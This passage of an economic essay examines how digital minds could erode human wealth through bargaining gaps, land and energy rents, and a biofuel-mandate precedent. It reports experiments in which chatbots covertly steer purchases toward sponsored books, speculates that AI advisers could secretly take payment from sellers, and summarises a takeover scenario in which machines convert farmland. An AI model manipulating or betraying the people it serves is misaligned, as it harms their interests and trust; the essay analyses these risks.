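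Hanson's scenario gives some reason to expect generations to behave alike. If most emulations are copies of the same thousand or so people, later copies who face the same choice as earlier ones will probably make the same decision. Each new generation would then add less risk than a group of strangers would.

Caplan thinks the risk would more likely rise. In a later summary at Econlib, he predicts that emulations would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their own generations, which could lead to conflict with humans. Suppose h starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points each generation, reaching 1% in the hundredth. The risk over all 100 generations is again about 40%, but the risk over the first 25 is only about 3%, so a peaceful start would be weak evidence that peace would last.

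### A drain on wealth

An expropriation either happens or it doesn't, but high prices, fees and bad contracts can take a little every year. Let H(t) be a household's wealth after t years. The household earns a return r on its wealth and spends a fraction k of it each year. The drain d is the further fraction that it loses to others, through overcharging and poor deals. Markups that sellers sustain by colluding are one source of it. If the three rates stay constant,

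H(t) = H(0) × e^((r − k − d)t)

where e is about 2.718. The table starts with $500,000 and sets r at 5% and k at 3%. For the last row, it assumes that the total wealth of the economy grows at 5% a year.

| | No drain | d = 1% | d = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of household wealth | 2% | 1% | −1% |
| Household wealth after a century | $3.7 million | $1.36 million | $184,000 |
| Share of total wealth, compared with the start | 5% | 1.8% | 0.25% |

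The household's share collapses in every column, even with no drain, because it spends part of its return while the rest of the economy reinvests. With d at 1%, it ends the century with 2.7 times its original money but less than a fiftieth of its original share. Whether that threatens its survival depends on how food prices change. With d at 3%, the household gets poorer in absolute terms and would be in trouble even if prices stayed the same.

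The formula overstates how well the household in the last column does, because it assumes spending shrinks along with wealth. People can't cut their meals in proportion to their savings. Suppose the household needs a fixed $15,000 a year, which is 3% of its wealth at the start. With d at 1%, it has about $7.2 million after a century, since its spending no longer grows with its wealth. With d at 3%, it runs out of money after 55 years.

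So a household can survive a permanent drain as long as the drain stays below r − k, which is 2% here. The margin might be wider in a very fast economy, because people don't eat more when machines think faster. If r were 100% a year and k still 3%, human wealth would grow even with a drain of 60%. Humans would become poorer only if d rose almost as high as r.

The size of d depends on which deals go badly. A household that overpays by 10% on everything it buys loses 10% of k, or 0.3% of its wealth a year. That is a nuisance, though a household with little wealth and a small basic income would feel it much more. A yearly fee of 2% on the whole $500,000 would use up the margin.

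### Losing everything within the law

In an online debate about AI risk, one participant argued that AI-run businesses could dispossess people without breaking any rule we now accept. Firms already use manipulative advertising and small print, lobby to rewrite laws, and win over their regulators. Far cleverer businesses with no goodwill towards humans would do all of this much better, and ordinary people would lose everything. The participant first said all humans would lose out, and later changed this to most.

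Advertising can raise k in the formula by persuading people to spend more, while small print raises d. Lobbying can raise d for everybody at once. If humans owned $100 trillion between them, a law that added one percentage point to d would take $1 trillion a year from them, enough to fund a great deal of lobbying.

The historical example in the debate was enclosure in England, where landowners used Acts of Parliament to fence off land that villagers had farmed and grazed in common. This was legal, and it left many villagers as landless labourers. An opponent replied that the main wave of enclosure, from about 1760 to 1830, probably helped to raise farm output, and that England then led an industrial revolution that eventually made every class richer. The opponent accepted that many people were worse off, especially at first, but argued that market reforms usually help more people than they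 hurt, and that any policy looks bad if you count only the people it hurts.

The first participant answered that most of the dispossessed stayed poor until they died, and the later gains went to other people. If a trillion AI systems and a handful of humans gained while most humans lost, winners would also far outnumber losers.

I think this is the decisive point against the reply, at least on human survival. When most minds are digital, a rule that helps most minds can ruin every biological human. The English example also depended on industry eventually needing the labourers' work, and Hanson's emulations wouldn't need human labour. But the example doesn't show that dispossession is likely. The villagers had customary rights that Parliament could extinguish and few votes to stop it, whereas people with shares and land titles would start from a stronger position.

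### What stronger bargainers take from weaker ones

Recent experiments give some idea of how large the drain could be when one side bargains better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent was given the retail price and a budget, and only the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost. The baseline was the result when two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, bargained with each other. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1.1 to 2.1% more than the baseline, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14% less.

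A household that spends 3% of its wealth a year and overpays by 2% loses only 0.06% of its wealth annually. Selling assets for too little is more dangerous. If the household replaced a fifth of its assets every year and got 7 to 14% too little for them, d would be 1.4 to 2.8%, about the level at which its wealth starts to shrink. It could avoid much of this loss by holding shares that trade at a public price. Land, houses and small businesses have no such price, so their owners have to negotiate.

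The weakest agents also made outright mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its budget in almost 12% of cases. Some agents told the seller their budget and then accepted more than the listed price. These models are old now, but a poor household might well use an old or very cheap model.

Newer models show a larger gap on cheaper goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who had no say once the bargaining started. In two of the four parallel runs, the company randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these gaps were about 13% and 12%. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

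People didn't notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Losses that nobody notices could continue for a long time. However, Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth having.

A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. Within one company's range, the better model tended to get more, but this pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. The weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations,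 compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for flagships. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before anyone signs could prevent most of these cases.

People who bargain for themselves do worse in some settings than in others. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at the end of a business-school negotiation course sold a property to OpenAI's GPT-5 and got 39.7% of the gains from the deal. If a meal costs a seller $5 and is worth $10 to a buyer, a buyer who got the students' share of the gains would pay about $8, or 50 cents more than under an even split. In a second exercise, about a job offer with several terms, the students got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half, but they had just been coached for that kind of negotiation. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap in simple haggling has probably grown.

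Advertising may be a bigger problem than haggling, because most shops don't haggle. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When people were also warned and the books were labelled "Sponsored", the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot instead had to hide that it was promoting them, 40.7% still picked a sponsored book, and people identified fewer than 10% of the promoted products.

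The experiment measured how much people's choices were steered, not how much they lost as a result. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people in the persuasion groups were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking $1. But a seller would promote whatever earned it the most. If the sponsored products cost 10% more and people still chose them at the same rates, the chatbot would raise average spending by about 4% compared with the search engine.

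### Would advisers of their own protect people?

If humans could hire the same AI systems that sellers use, the difference in skill should mostly disappear. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals to give everybody a basic agent and to create credentials that let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. It adds that agents could weaken online platforms' hold over their users.

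Equal access may be hard to maintain, because a better negotiator is worth more to a large seller than to any one customer. Saving 2% on $16,000 of necessities is worth $320 a year to a household. The same 2% is worth $320 million to a firm with a million such customers, so the firm can afford far more computing power. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) identifies the number of agents a person has as a source of advantage, along with access to agents and their quality. Customers could buy as a group and share the cost of one very good negotiator.

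An adviser's fee also reduces a household's wealth, so an adviser who charges 1% of assets a year to prevent losses of 1% a year leaves the household no better off.

Good instructions might matter as well as good models, though the evidence conflicts. *Agentic Interactions* compared direct bargaining by people with bargaining by agents that people had instructed. Results were at least as unequal with agents, and depended on who had written the instructions. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

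In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience was the most important setting. Each agent's instructions stated how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the gains were split. A seller who knows that a family needs food by Friday may simply wait, even if the family has told its adviser to bargain as if it had all year. Stored food might then help the family more than a cleverer adviser would.

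People also tend to overrule good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI system that played the game better than people do. One version suggested moves, another commented on the player's own ideas, and a third could take over. Players liked the first best (44%) and the third much less (19%), but only the third significantly raised the group's total gains. With the other two, players changed or ignored good suggestions. When someone handed over control, players without help gained too, because the AI system found trades that benefited both sides. Such shared gains are less likely when the only thing to settle is the price of a meal.

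A household that hands over all its buying must trust its adviser completely. The optimists in the online debate expected people to have AI guardians that would act for them as lawyers and financial advisers do now. A sceptic asked how anyone could choose between two advisers who agree completely about the next three months but disagree about the next five years. The optimists answered that advisers would build up track records and that several could watch one another, with rewards for reporting a betrayal and penalties for keeping quiet about it. This should work reasonably well for groceries, where a household can compare bills every week, but less well for pensions and land sales, where mistakes cost the most and take decades to show.

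The adviser's monitors would also need to be independent of it and of the seller's agent. If all three were copies of one model, they might share blind spots or favour one another. An adviser could also take payment from sellers, and the e-book experiment suggests that most of its clients wouldn't notice.

Even a loyal and skilful adviser has to work within existing law. It can read the small print, but it can't stop a digital majority from voting for rules that make the terms worse. It also can't persuade a seller to supply food for less than it costs to produce, and that cost includes whatever a computing firm would pay for the same field.

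## Solar panels on farmland: people and machines bidding for the same land and energy

A computing firm can outbid a farmer for a field without wishing anybody harm. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that enough such bids could end the human species. In his book *Robot*, he wrote that robot firms in a completely free market would compete for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People would then be unable to buy what they need to live. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quotes the passage in his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* and calls it a textbook dystopia.

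Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge to North America rose, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced almost all of them within a few thousand years. Unlike the marsupials, humans own the land at the start, so a robot firm that wants a field has to pay a human for it, and that money can buy food.

He also allowed for "some breathing room", because real markets aren't completely free. Governments could tax the robot industries to keep people comfortable, perhaps for a long while. So he was predicting what would happen to prices if nobody intervened.

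### What changes when nobody can make more land

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz built a model that helps show when Moravec would be right. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek starts from the idea that people and intelligent machines have the same basic role in an economy. Both supply labour and use up scarce resources to keep going, though people eat food and machines run on electricity.

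The simplest version of the model leaves out land:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output Y depends on capital K and on labour, which is the sum of human labour H and machine labour M. Adding the two means a machine can replace a person in any job. Doubling every input doubles output, and competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output.

Now add one machine. It produces as much as it costs to hire, but it also makes labour a little less scarce and capital a little scarcer. The wage falls, the return on capital rises, and the two effects cancel exactly:

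(H + M) × (change in wage) + K × (change in return on capital) = 0

If there are a thousand workers, human and machine, and the wage falls by one cent an hour, the workers lose a total of $10 an hour and the owners of capital gain the same amount.

Wages can recover, because the higher return encourages investors to build more capital. If K grows in proportion to H + M, the wage returns to its original level. The human share of income shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, but each person can buy as much as before. Automation alone therefore doesn't make food unaffordable, as long as investors can build more of everything production needs.

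They can't build more land. Epoch AI adds it to the textbook formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c

Here L is all labour, human and machine, T is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. It multiplies labour and capital but holds land and technology fixed. All figures are relative to the start.

| Labour and capital | Output | Wage | Rent per acre | Hours of work needed to rent an acre |
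|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 40 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 0.16 | 1,585 | 10,000 |

Wages fall fairly slowly in this example. Workers are hurt mostly by rent, which rises exactly as fast as output. Better technology raises A, which lifts wages and rents by the same factor, so the last column doesn't change. But workers can then afford more of the things that take little land to make.

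Inventors would have to find ways of using less land to bring the last column down. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to try, because the scarcest input is the one most worth saving. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives skyscrapers as an example of an invention prompted by high land prices. Epoch AI is doubtful about the very long run, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Invention therefore has to slow down at some point.

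Land also limited output for most of history, which kept most people poor. But wages could not stay below what a worker needed to eat, because some workers would die, labour would become scarcer and pay would recover. Epoch AI points out that machines would remove this lower limit. If a machine's electricity costs less than a worker's food, owners will keep adding machines even after wages fall too low for a human to live on.

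People who don't work for a living would still face the higher rents. Houses would need land even if factories didn't. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a city in which rich owners take the best places near the centre and everyone else moves to the edge and spends longer travelling.

Korinek argues that relative prices are what matter, in reply to technologists who expect AI to make everything cheaper. Goods can't all become cheaper relative to one another. If computers get cheaper relative to bread, for example, the same computer buys less bread. Korinek thinks wages, computers and robots could all fall in price relative to housing, energy and food. People who live on their wages would then be able to buy less of all three.

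The squeeze might be hard to see coming, because machines would at first compete mostly for things that people hardly use, such as silicon, while people enjoyed cheap goods and services. Competition for land and energy would become fierce only later. Korinek and Stiglitz add that people could respond to the cost of space and schooling by having too few children to replace themselves, so the squeeze might not end in famine.

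### What one person's plot could earn

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 0.2 hectares per person. That is about half an acre, the size of the plot that grew the invented household's 1,000 meals. The food a person eats supplies about 100 watts, averaged over day and night.

Suppose a firm covers the plot with solar panels instead, leaving no gaps. Sunlight in a fairly sunny place averages about 200 watts per square metre over the whole year, nights included, and ordinary panels turn about 20% of it into electricity:

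2,000 m² × 200 W/m² × 20% = 80,000 W

The panels would provide 800 times as much energy as the food did. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds could run on as little, the panels would power 4,000 of them.

Today's chips are much less efficient. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman suggests that Nvidia's H100 chip may do about as much computation as a brain. It draws around 700 watts at full load, so the plot could power about 114 of them, not counting cooling. At the prices Shulman mentions, those chips would cost a few million dollars. At present the chips are the scarce input, and the land is a small part of the total cost. But factories can make more chips, and Korinek is certain that the same computing power will cost much less within a few years.

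The rent a firm would pay for the plot depends on the price of electricity. If power sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the plot's annual output of about 700,000 kilowatt-hours is worth $35,000. If the panels, wiring and upkeep cost $29,000 a year, the firm can offer up to $6,000 in rent. That is $12,000 an acre, the same rent that raised the cost of a meal from $5 to $10 in the earlier example.

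If the price of power rises 20%, from 5 cents to 6, the rent the firm can offer more than doubles. The firm takes in another $7,000 a year and can offer $13,000, which would add a further $7 to the cost of every meal.

The buyers of the power could easily afford a rent of $6,000, which comes to $1.50 a year for each of the 4,000 minds sharing it. Cheap copying also helps the landowner. When digital workers compete their wages down to the cost of hardware and power, they can't keep what they produce beyond that cost. If hardware makers are also competing, that surplus goes to whoever owns what nobody can copy, which may be the land.

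More efficient chips would therefore reduce the land that each mind needs but increase what a firm could earn from an acre. Farmers would benefit if the number of minds stayed the same, but rents would go up if owners used the savings to run more minds.

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere, roughly 10,000 times the power people use now. Shulman estimates that capturing 5 or 10% of it would provide around a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 minds as efficient as a human brain or 10,000 robots as efficient as a human body.

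An AI worker doesn't sleep, so it can put in 8,760 hours a year. Shulman prices its time at $100 an hour or more, a wage that millions of Americans already earn, and arrives at over $50 billion worth of skilled work per person per year. (At exactly $100 an hour it would be $44 billion.)

That figure uses today's wages, which would fall if the supply of labour grew so much. It also doesn't mean that a bean field would sell for billions of dollars. The estimate is more useful as a measure of demand for space. Supplying a million watts for each of eight billion people would take about 200 million square kilometres of ordinary panels, and the Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land. Even panels twice as efficient would cover two-thirds of that land. An economy of that size would have to build at sea, expand into space or take over farmland.

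### Why shopping around would not help

The same competition for land and power would also raise household bills for housing and water. The cement and steel in a new house take energy to make, as does the fertiliser on a field.

The household spends $16,000 a year on necessities and has $4,000 to spare. Suppose that land and energy, directly or through other goods, account for 30% of that spending, or $4,800. If both double in price, the bill rises to $20,800 and the household is $800 short. It can't avoid the shortfall by switching from one necessity to another. A greenhouse can save land, but heating it takes energy. A flat far from the city may have a lower rent, but travel costs more.

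Switching shops would not avoid the cost of land either. Competition among sellers can remove a $1 markup on a meal, but if the meal costs $10 to supply, including the land, even efficient sellers would charge $10.

Some farmers who owned their fields might turn down the rent and sell their crops at the old price, as a gift to their customers. They and their heirs would have to do this every year, while panel firms offered more and more for the land.

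The competition argument does apply to power companies. If they can find cheap new places for panels, competition between them will lower the price of electricity, and so the rent that a panel firm can offer for a farm. The disagreement about Moravec's prediction is mainly about whether they can find such places.

### Is Manhattan surrounded by farmland?

Two commenters argued over it in *How safe are uploads*, an old discussion on the forum LessWrong about emulations, or "uploads". One of them, with the username Constant, thought free trade with uploads would benefit humans. Uploads could replace doctors and academics without reducing the food supply. People would starve only if uploads took over the farmland, and everyone in the discussion assumed that uploads needed very little of anything.

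The opponent answered that uploads need some resources, and that owners would keep copying them until they filled all the available space. A person needs land for food and a home, and the rent on that land must at least match what the landowner could earn by filling it with uploads. The opponent compared a human among uploads to a creature that eats the entire harvest of an American state but can do only one person's work. Such a creature could never earn enough to feed itself.

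Constant pointed to Manhattan, where skyscrapers already pack a great many people onto little land. Rents there are very high, but nobody starves because of them. Demolishing the skyscrapers would lower rents but would hardly make the country better off.

The opponent had a good reply. Food prices in Manhattan reflect the rent of distant farmland, because the island is next to a large, thinly populated continent. On this view, uploads would eventually make land everywhere as expensive as land in Manhattan, which would cause mass starvation.

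Constant thought that "eventually" was a long way off, and compared a box full of uploads to a port that opens onto a new Japan. The first few ports would be very profitable, but each new one would add less, and investors would stop building them long before they had covered the countryside. The opponent replied that copying is so quick that uploads would reach the ultimate limit on resources almost at once. Constant had accepted from the start that an argument from that limit was strong, but wanted to discuss what happened before then.

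The two mostly disagreed about timing. Shulman puts present human energy use at around 10^13 watts. At 20 watts each, that much power would run 500 billion digital minds, or about 60 for every human. Solar panels to supply it would cover about 250,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. A digital majority could therefore exist without using any farmland. If each mind needed 700 watts, 500 billion minds would require nearly 9 million square kilometres of panels, almost the area of the Sahara.

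The next table shows how many times a machine economy that starts at 10^13 watts could double before it ran out of room. The calculation assumes ordinary panels and the same average sunlight everywhere.

| Space in use | Doublings so far | Time if use doubles yearly | Time if use doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sahara | 5 | 5 years | 5 months |
| All land on Earth | 9 | 9 years | 9 months |
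| All land and sea | 11 | 11 years | 11 months |
| The rest of the solar system | 42 | 42 years | 3.5 years |

The last row uses Shulman's estimate that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much usable energy as the Earth, which is enough for only 31 more doublings. At today's rates of growth, Constant's long wait would last for centuries. If the economy doubled every few weeks, as Hanson's emulation economy does, the opponent's view would be closer to the truth.

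Spare desert protects farms because, as long as some remains, the rent of a farm can exceed that of desert only by what the farm's location saves. Suppose desert land is free, but delivering the plot's 80 kilowatts from the desert costs $3,000 a year more than producing it on the farm. Competition among desert producers keeps the price of that power at $32,000 a year, so a firm that spends $29,000 producing it on the farm can pay at most $3,000 in rent. The cost of a meal then rises from $5 to $7, which the household can still afford.

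The sea and outer space would work the same way, but at a higher cost. Shulman notes that most of the Earth's natural resources lie outside any country's territory, and that computers have little need to be on Earth, since they could orbit the Sun and send back drug designs. Korinek also expects that high land prices might eventually lead machines to settle elsewhere, and that nuclear fusion could make energy easier to obtain. Fusion plants take up far less room than solar panels, so they would also relieve the pressure on farmland.

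Heat also limits how much energy machines can use on Earth. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and if machines release more than the planet can radiate into space, Earth will become too hot for people. Shulman regards this as the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around. Fusion would not help. A strict cap on heat would push machines off the planet and spare the farms, but it would make electricity on Earth more expensive for everyone.

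Machines might take over farmland even while plenty of desert remained. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, including one that nobody intends. In this scenario, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and pledge their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and the only humans who still matter economically are the few who own robots. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and most of the remaining people die within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide.

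Critch and Tsimerman offer this as something to prevent, not as a forecast, and they give no prices or areas. Panels on all the world's cropland would produce around 60 times as much power as people use today, so the machine economy in their story must either be very large or build with little regard for location. The second is possible because farmland is flat and already has roads, water and often a power line. They also don't explain what happened to the money the landowners received. Their story works only if most people owned no land or sold it too early.

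Governments could forbid panels on good farmland, as planning laws in some places already do. Shulman doubts that building restrictions would hold against rewards of this size. If permitting construction could make a country's people a hundred times richer, some country would permit it, and others would feel pressure to follow, partly for military reasons. Food could become expensive even if only some farmland were converted, because crops trade across borders. But a country that kept its farms and its harvest for its own people could feed them even if world prices rose sharply, provided that its voters, some of them perhaps digital, were willing to give up the income.

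### Food from electricity

People might not need the fields to grow food. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, which a factory can make by splitting water with electricity, and these bacteria can be made into an edible, protein-rich flour. If such factories turn 10% of their electricity into food energy, feeding one person takes a steady 1,000 watts, which 25 square metres of solar panels can supply. That is one-eightieth of the 0.2 hectares that a person's crops occupy.

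The land that grows one person's crops could instead hold solar panels to power 4,000 efficient digital minds, but a person who lives on factory food would use only as much power as 50 of them. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $440 a year, or 44 cents a meal.

Suppose the rest of the meal still costs $4, as it did when land made up $1 of the $5, and the seller adds the usual $1. The household can pay $10, so it could afford these meals until the price of power reached about 57 cents, more than eleven times the starting price. Its other bills would also rise, so its actual limit would be lower. Even so, cheap factory food would limit how much a shortage of fields could raise the price of a meal.

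It would also tie that price more closely to electricity, which the machines need most. The change would be a huge undertaking, since feeding eight billion people this way would take about 8 × 10^12 watts, nearly as much as Shulman's figure for all the energy people use now. People also need fats and vitamins, and would probably want food with more flavour than flour. Sellers would have to think a shrinking human market was worth building the factories for, and the factories would need to be running before the farms closed.

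### Owning as much as you use

Higher land prices make landowners richer. Whether they ruin a household depends on how much land it owns compared with how much it uses. Let R be the yearly rent of an acre, x the number of acres the household owns and u the number that it takes to supply what the household buys. Let z be its income from everything except land, and b its spending on everything except land. The household can pay its bills while

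z + R × x ≥ b + R × u

If x is at least as large as u, a rise in R can't hurt, because the household gains at least as much as it pays. If x is smaller, the household fails when R goes above

(z − b) / (u − x)

The invented household shows how much difference a small plot makes. For simplicity, the example counts only the half-acre that grows the household's food, so u is 0.5. The household's total income starts at $20,000 in every row, and it spends $15,000 on everything other than that land.

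| Land owned | Share of starting income that comes from land | Rent per acre at which the household fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 |
| A quarter of an acre | $500 | $18,000 |
| Half an acre | $1,000 | Never |

Likewise, a household that owns enough solar panels to cover its own energy use, including the energy that goes into the goods it buys, doesn't lose when power becomes expensive. For food, it could own shares in a farmland fund instead of the particular field that feeds it, as long as the fund's rents rose with everyone else's.

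Humans as a group start from a good position because they own all the cropland. But most city dwellers own no farmland, and many rent their homes. They depend on wages, pensions or savings. Wages would probably fall, and a bank deposit pays the same interest whatever happens to rents. Shares in chip makers might not help much either, because competition would push down the profit on anything factories can copy.

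Owners would also be tempted to sell. At an annual rent of $12,000 an acre and an interest rate of 5%, half an acre is worth $120,000. A family that sells it and invests the money receives $6,000 a year, the same as the plot's rent. If the rent then doubles, the land used to grow the family's food adds $12,000 a year to its food bill, but the investment still pays $6,000.

Korinek and Stiglitz think many people would sell. Humans may be less patient than AI systems, and the AI systems could offer more than any human buyer because they would earn more from the land. The economists therefore suggest forbidding people to sell some of their property to AI systems, creating a kind of human "reservation". Because energy is used up, the equivalent would be a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Governments could instead pay everyone an income that rises with the prices of land and energy.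 All of this assumes that the AI systems respect the rules.

A tax on land rent could pay for such an income without reducing the amount of land, whereas taxes on wages or investment discourage work and building. In the Korinek–Stiglitz model, a government that taxes these rents can compensate everyone who loses from automation without leaving the owners worse off than before. The tax would take away a landowner's protection, as the household found when the government taxed its half-acre. An equal payment to every human would replace that protection and also reach people who had never owned anything.

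Shulman isn't worried about human poverty because governments already redistribute a large part of national income. If output rose a hundredfold, redistributing the same fraction would make people far richer than they are now. He imagines voters choosing between a wage of $500,000 a year and a $100 million share of resource revenue. But the money has to reach humans. Norway and Alaska share their oil income widely, while in some other countries a small elite steals it. And if every digital mind could claim a payment too, each payment would shrink as more copies were made.

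National borders would also matter. Shulman notes that Singapore has around 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. A Singaporean's equal share of the country is 125 square metres, one-sixteenth of the plot that feeds a person, while an Australian's or a Canadian's is more than 300,000. Singapore could buy land or shares abroad, but a poor and crowded country could not. Shulman suggests giving each country a quota for the heat it may release, perhaps in proportion to its human population. People in crowded countries would then own something that machines needed to buy. But the country leading in AI might claim the oceans and outer space before anyone agreed how to share them. Shulman therefore thinks other countries should ask for treaties now, while that country still needs their help.

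## Maize for motor fuel: richer buyers' energy demand and the price of food

The share of the American maize crop used to make ethanol, an alcohol blended into petrol, rose from 14% in 2005 to 40% in 2011, according to *The Effect of the US Ethanol Mandate on Corn Prices* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2013). The price of maize also rose, from about $2 a bushel in 2006 to almost $8 in 2008, and the prices of rice, wheat and soybeans rose by similar amounts.

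The ecologist Salvador Pueyo treats biofuels as a precedent for a world run by superintelligent machines. Nick Bostrom had suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, replied that the suggestion fails if most of the growth is in virtual goods while food still depends on limited resources. Food prices would then rise too, and a tiny share might not keep a person alive. Pueyo also doubts that humans would keep their share, because firms that pay them dividends have less to reinvest and so grow more slowly than firms that pay none.

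Pueyo mentions biofuels only in a parenthesis, as a factor in recent famines, and gives no figures. But economists have measured ethanol's effect on food prices fairly carefully.

### Demand set by law

In 2005 Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires companies that refine or import motor fuel to use a minimum amount of biofuel each year. Congress roughly doubled the requirement in 2007. The new minimum was 9 billion gallons for 2008 and 15.2 billion for 2012, and maize ethanol could supply up to 13.2 billion of the 2012 total.

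A company under this rule can't buy much less when maize becomes expensive. It pays the higher price and passes the cost on to drivers, who hardly notice because ethanol makes up only a tenth of what they buy. Yet a 15-gallon tank of that blend uses about half a bushel of maize, enough to give one person 2,000 calories a day for 25 days. (About a third of the food value comes back as animal feed.)

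Rigid demand also makes bad harvests worse for everyone else. If fuel takes 40 of every 100 bushels and a drought destroys 15, the other users get 45 bushels instead of 60, a quarter less. Carter and colleagues estimated that maize prices in 2012, a drought year, would have been about 40% lower without the mandate.

Higher maize prices spread to other crops, so a family that never eats maize could still pay more for bread. Farmers plant maize where they used to plant soybeans, and livestock owners feed their animals wheat if it is cheaper per calorie. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated that the standard's 2007 expansion raised the price of maize by 31%, wheat by 20% and soybeans by 19%, though the range for soybeans included no effect. American farmers planted 8.7% more maize as a result, and total cropland grew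 by 2.4%.

### Using the weather to measure the effect

Ethanol was one of several things pushing prices up. Australia had a long drought, people in Asia were eating more meat, grain stores were low, the dollar was weak, and Vietnam and India temporarily banned rice exports. To isolate the effect of ethanol, economists need to know how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices. The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price.

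Comparing prices with harvests gives a wrong estimate of how much farmers respond to price. In 2004, for example, a fungus called soybean rust reached the United States, and some farmers switched to maize to avoid it. Soybean prices rose because less was planted. Someone who didn't know about the fungus would see high prices alongside low planting and conclude that farmers respond little to price.

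Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, used the weather to solve this problem. They combined maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, which provide about 75% of the calories in the world's food production, into a single calorie total. For each crop and country, they estimated the long-run trend in yield per hectare and treated departures from it as luck, mostly due to weather.

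A bad harvest raises prices for reasons unrelated to how much people want to eat, so the fall in consumption that follows shows the elasticity of demand. The bad harvest also runs down grain stores, which raises the price farmers expect next year. The method's new step was to estimate the elasticity of supply from how much more farmers then grow.

Both elasticities turned out to be small. In Roberts and Schlenker's 2010 working paper of the same title, supply elasticities ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 and demand elasticities from −0.05 to −0.08. The effect of diverting food into fuel is then roughly

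price rise = share of calories diverted / (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

The mandate at its 2009 level required about 5% of the world's calories from the four crops. With a supply elasticity of 0.10 and a demand elasticity of −0.07, the price would rise by 5% / 0.17, or about 29%. The working paper's estimate, which allows for uncertainty in both elasticities, was about 30%. At that price, farmers would produce about 3.5% more calories and people and livestock would consume 1.5% less, which together would supply the 5% used for fuel.

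The main result in the published version is a price rise of 20%, with a 95% range of 14 to 35%, if a third of the calories return as animal feed. Cruder methods without the weather correction implied rises of 60% or 200% from the same data.

Even a 30% rise is far less than the near-quadrupling of maize prices between 2006 and 2008. Roberts and Schlenker concluded that other causes probably mattered more in that spike.

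### Why other estimates are higher or lower

*Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (2017), by Carter, Rausser and Smith, estimates that the 2007 expansion raised maize prices by 31% in the long run, with a 90% range of 5 to 95%. The method separates temporary shocks from lasting ones. After one bad harvest, traders can soften the price rise by selling grain from storage, but storage can't make up for a permanent increase in demand. Traders began storing extra maize in the autumn of 2006, before most of the increase in ethanol production, so prices rose early. If investors expect machines that will need land, rents might similarly rise before those machines exist.

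The similar figure from Lark and colleagues is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the economist Aaron Smith co-wrote both papers. At the low end, a study by Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck, cited by Carter and colleagues, found that moving land into maize for ethanol raised maize prices by less than 10%. But that estimate covers only 2007, when ethanol production was still growing quickly.

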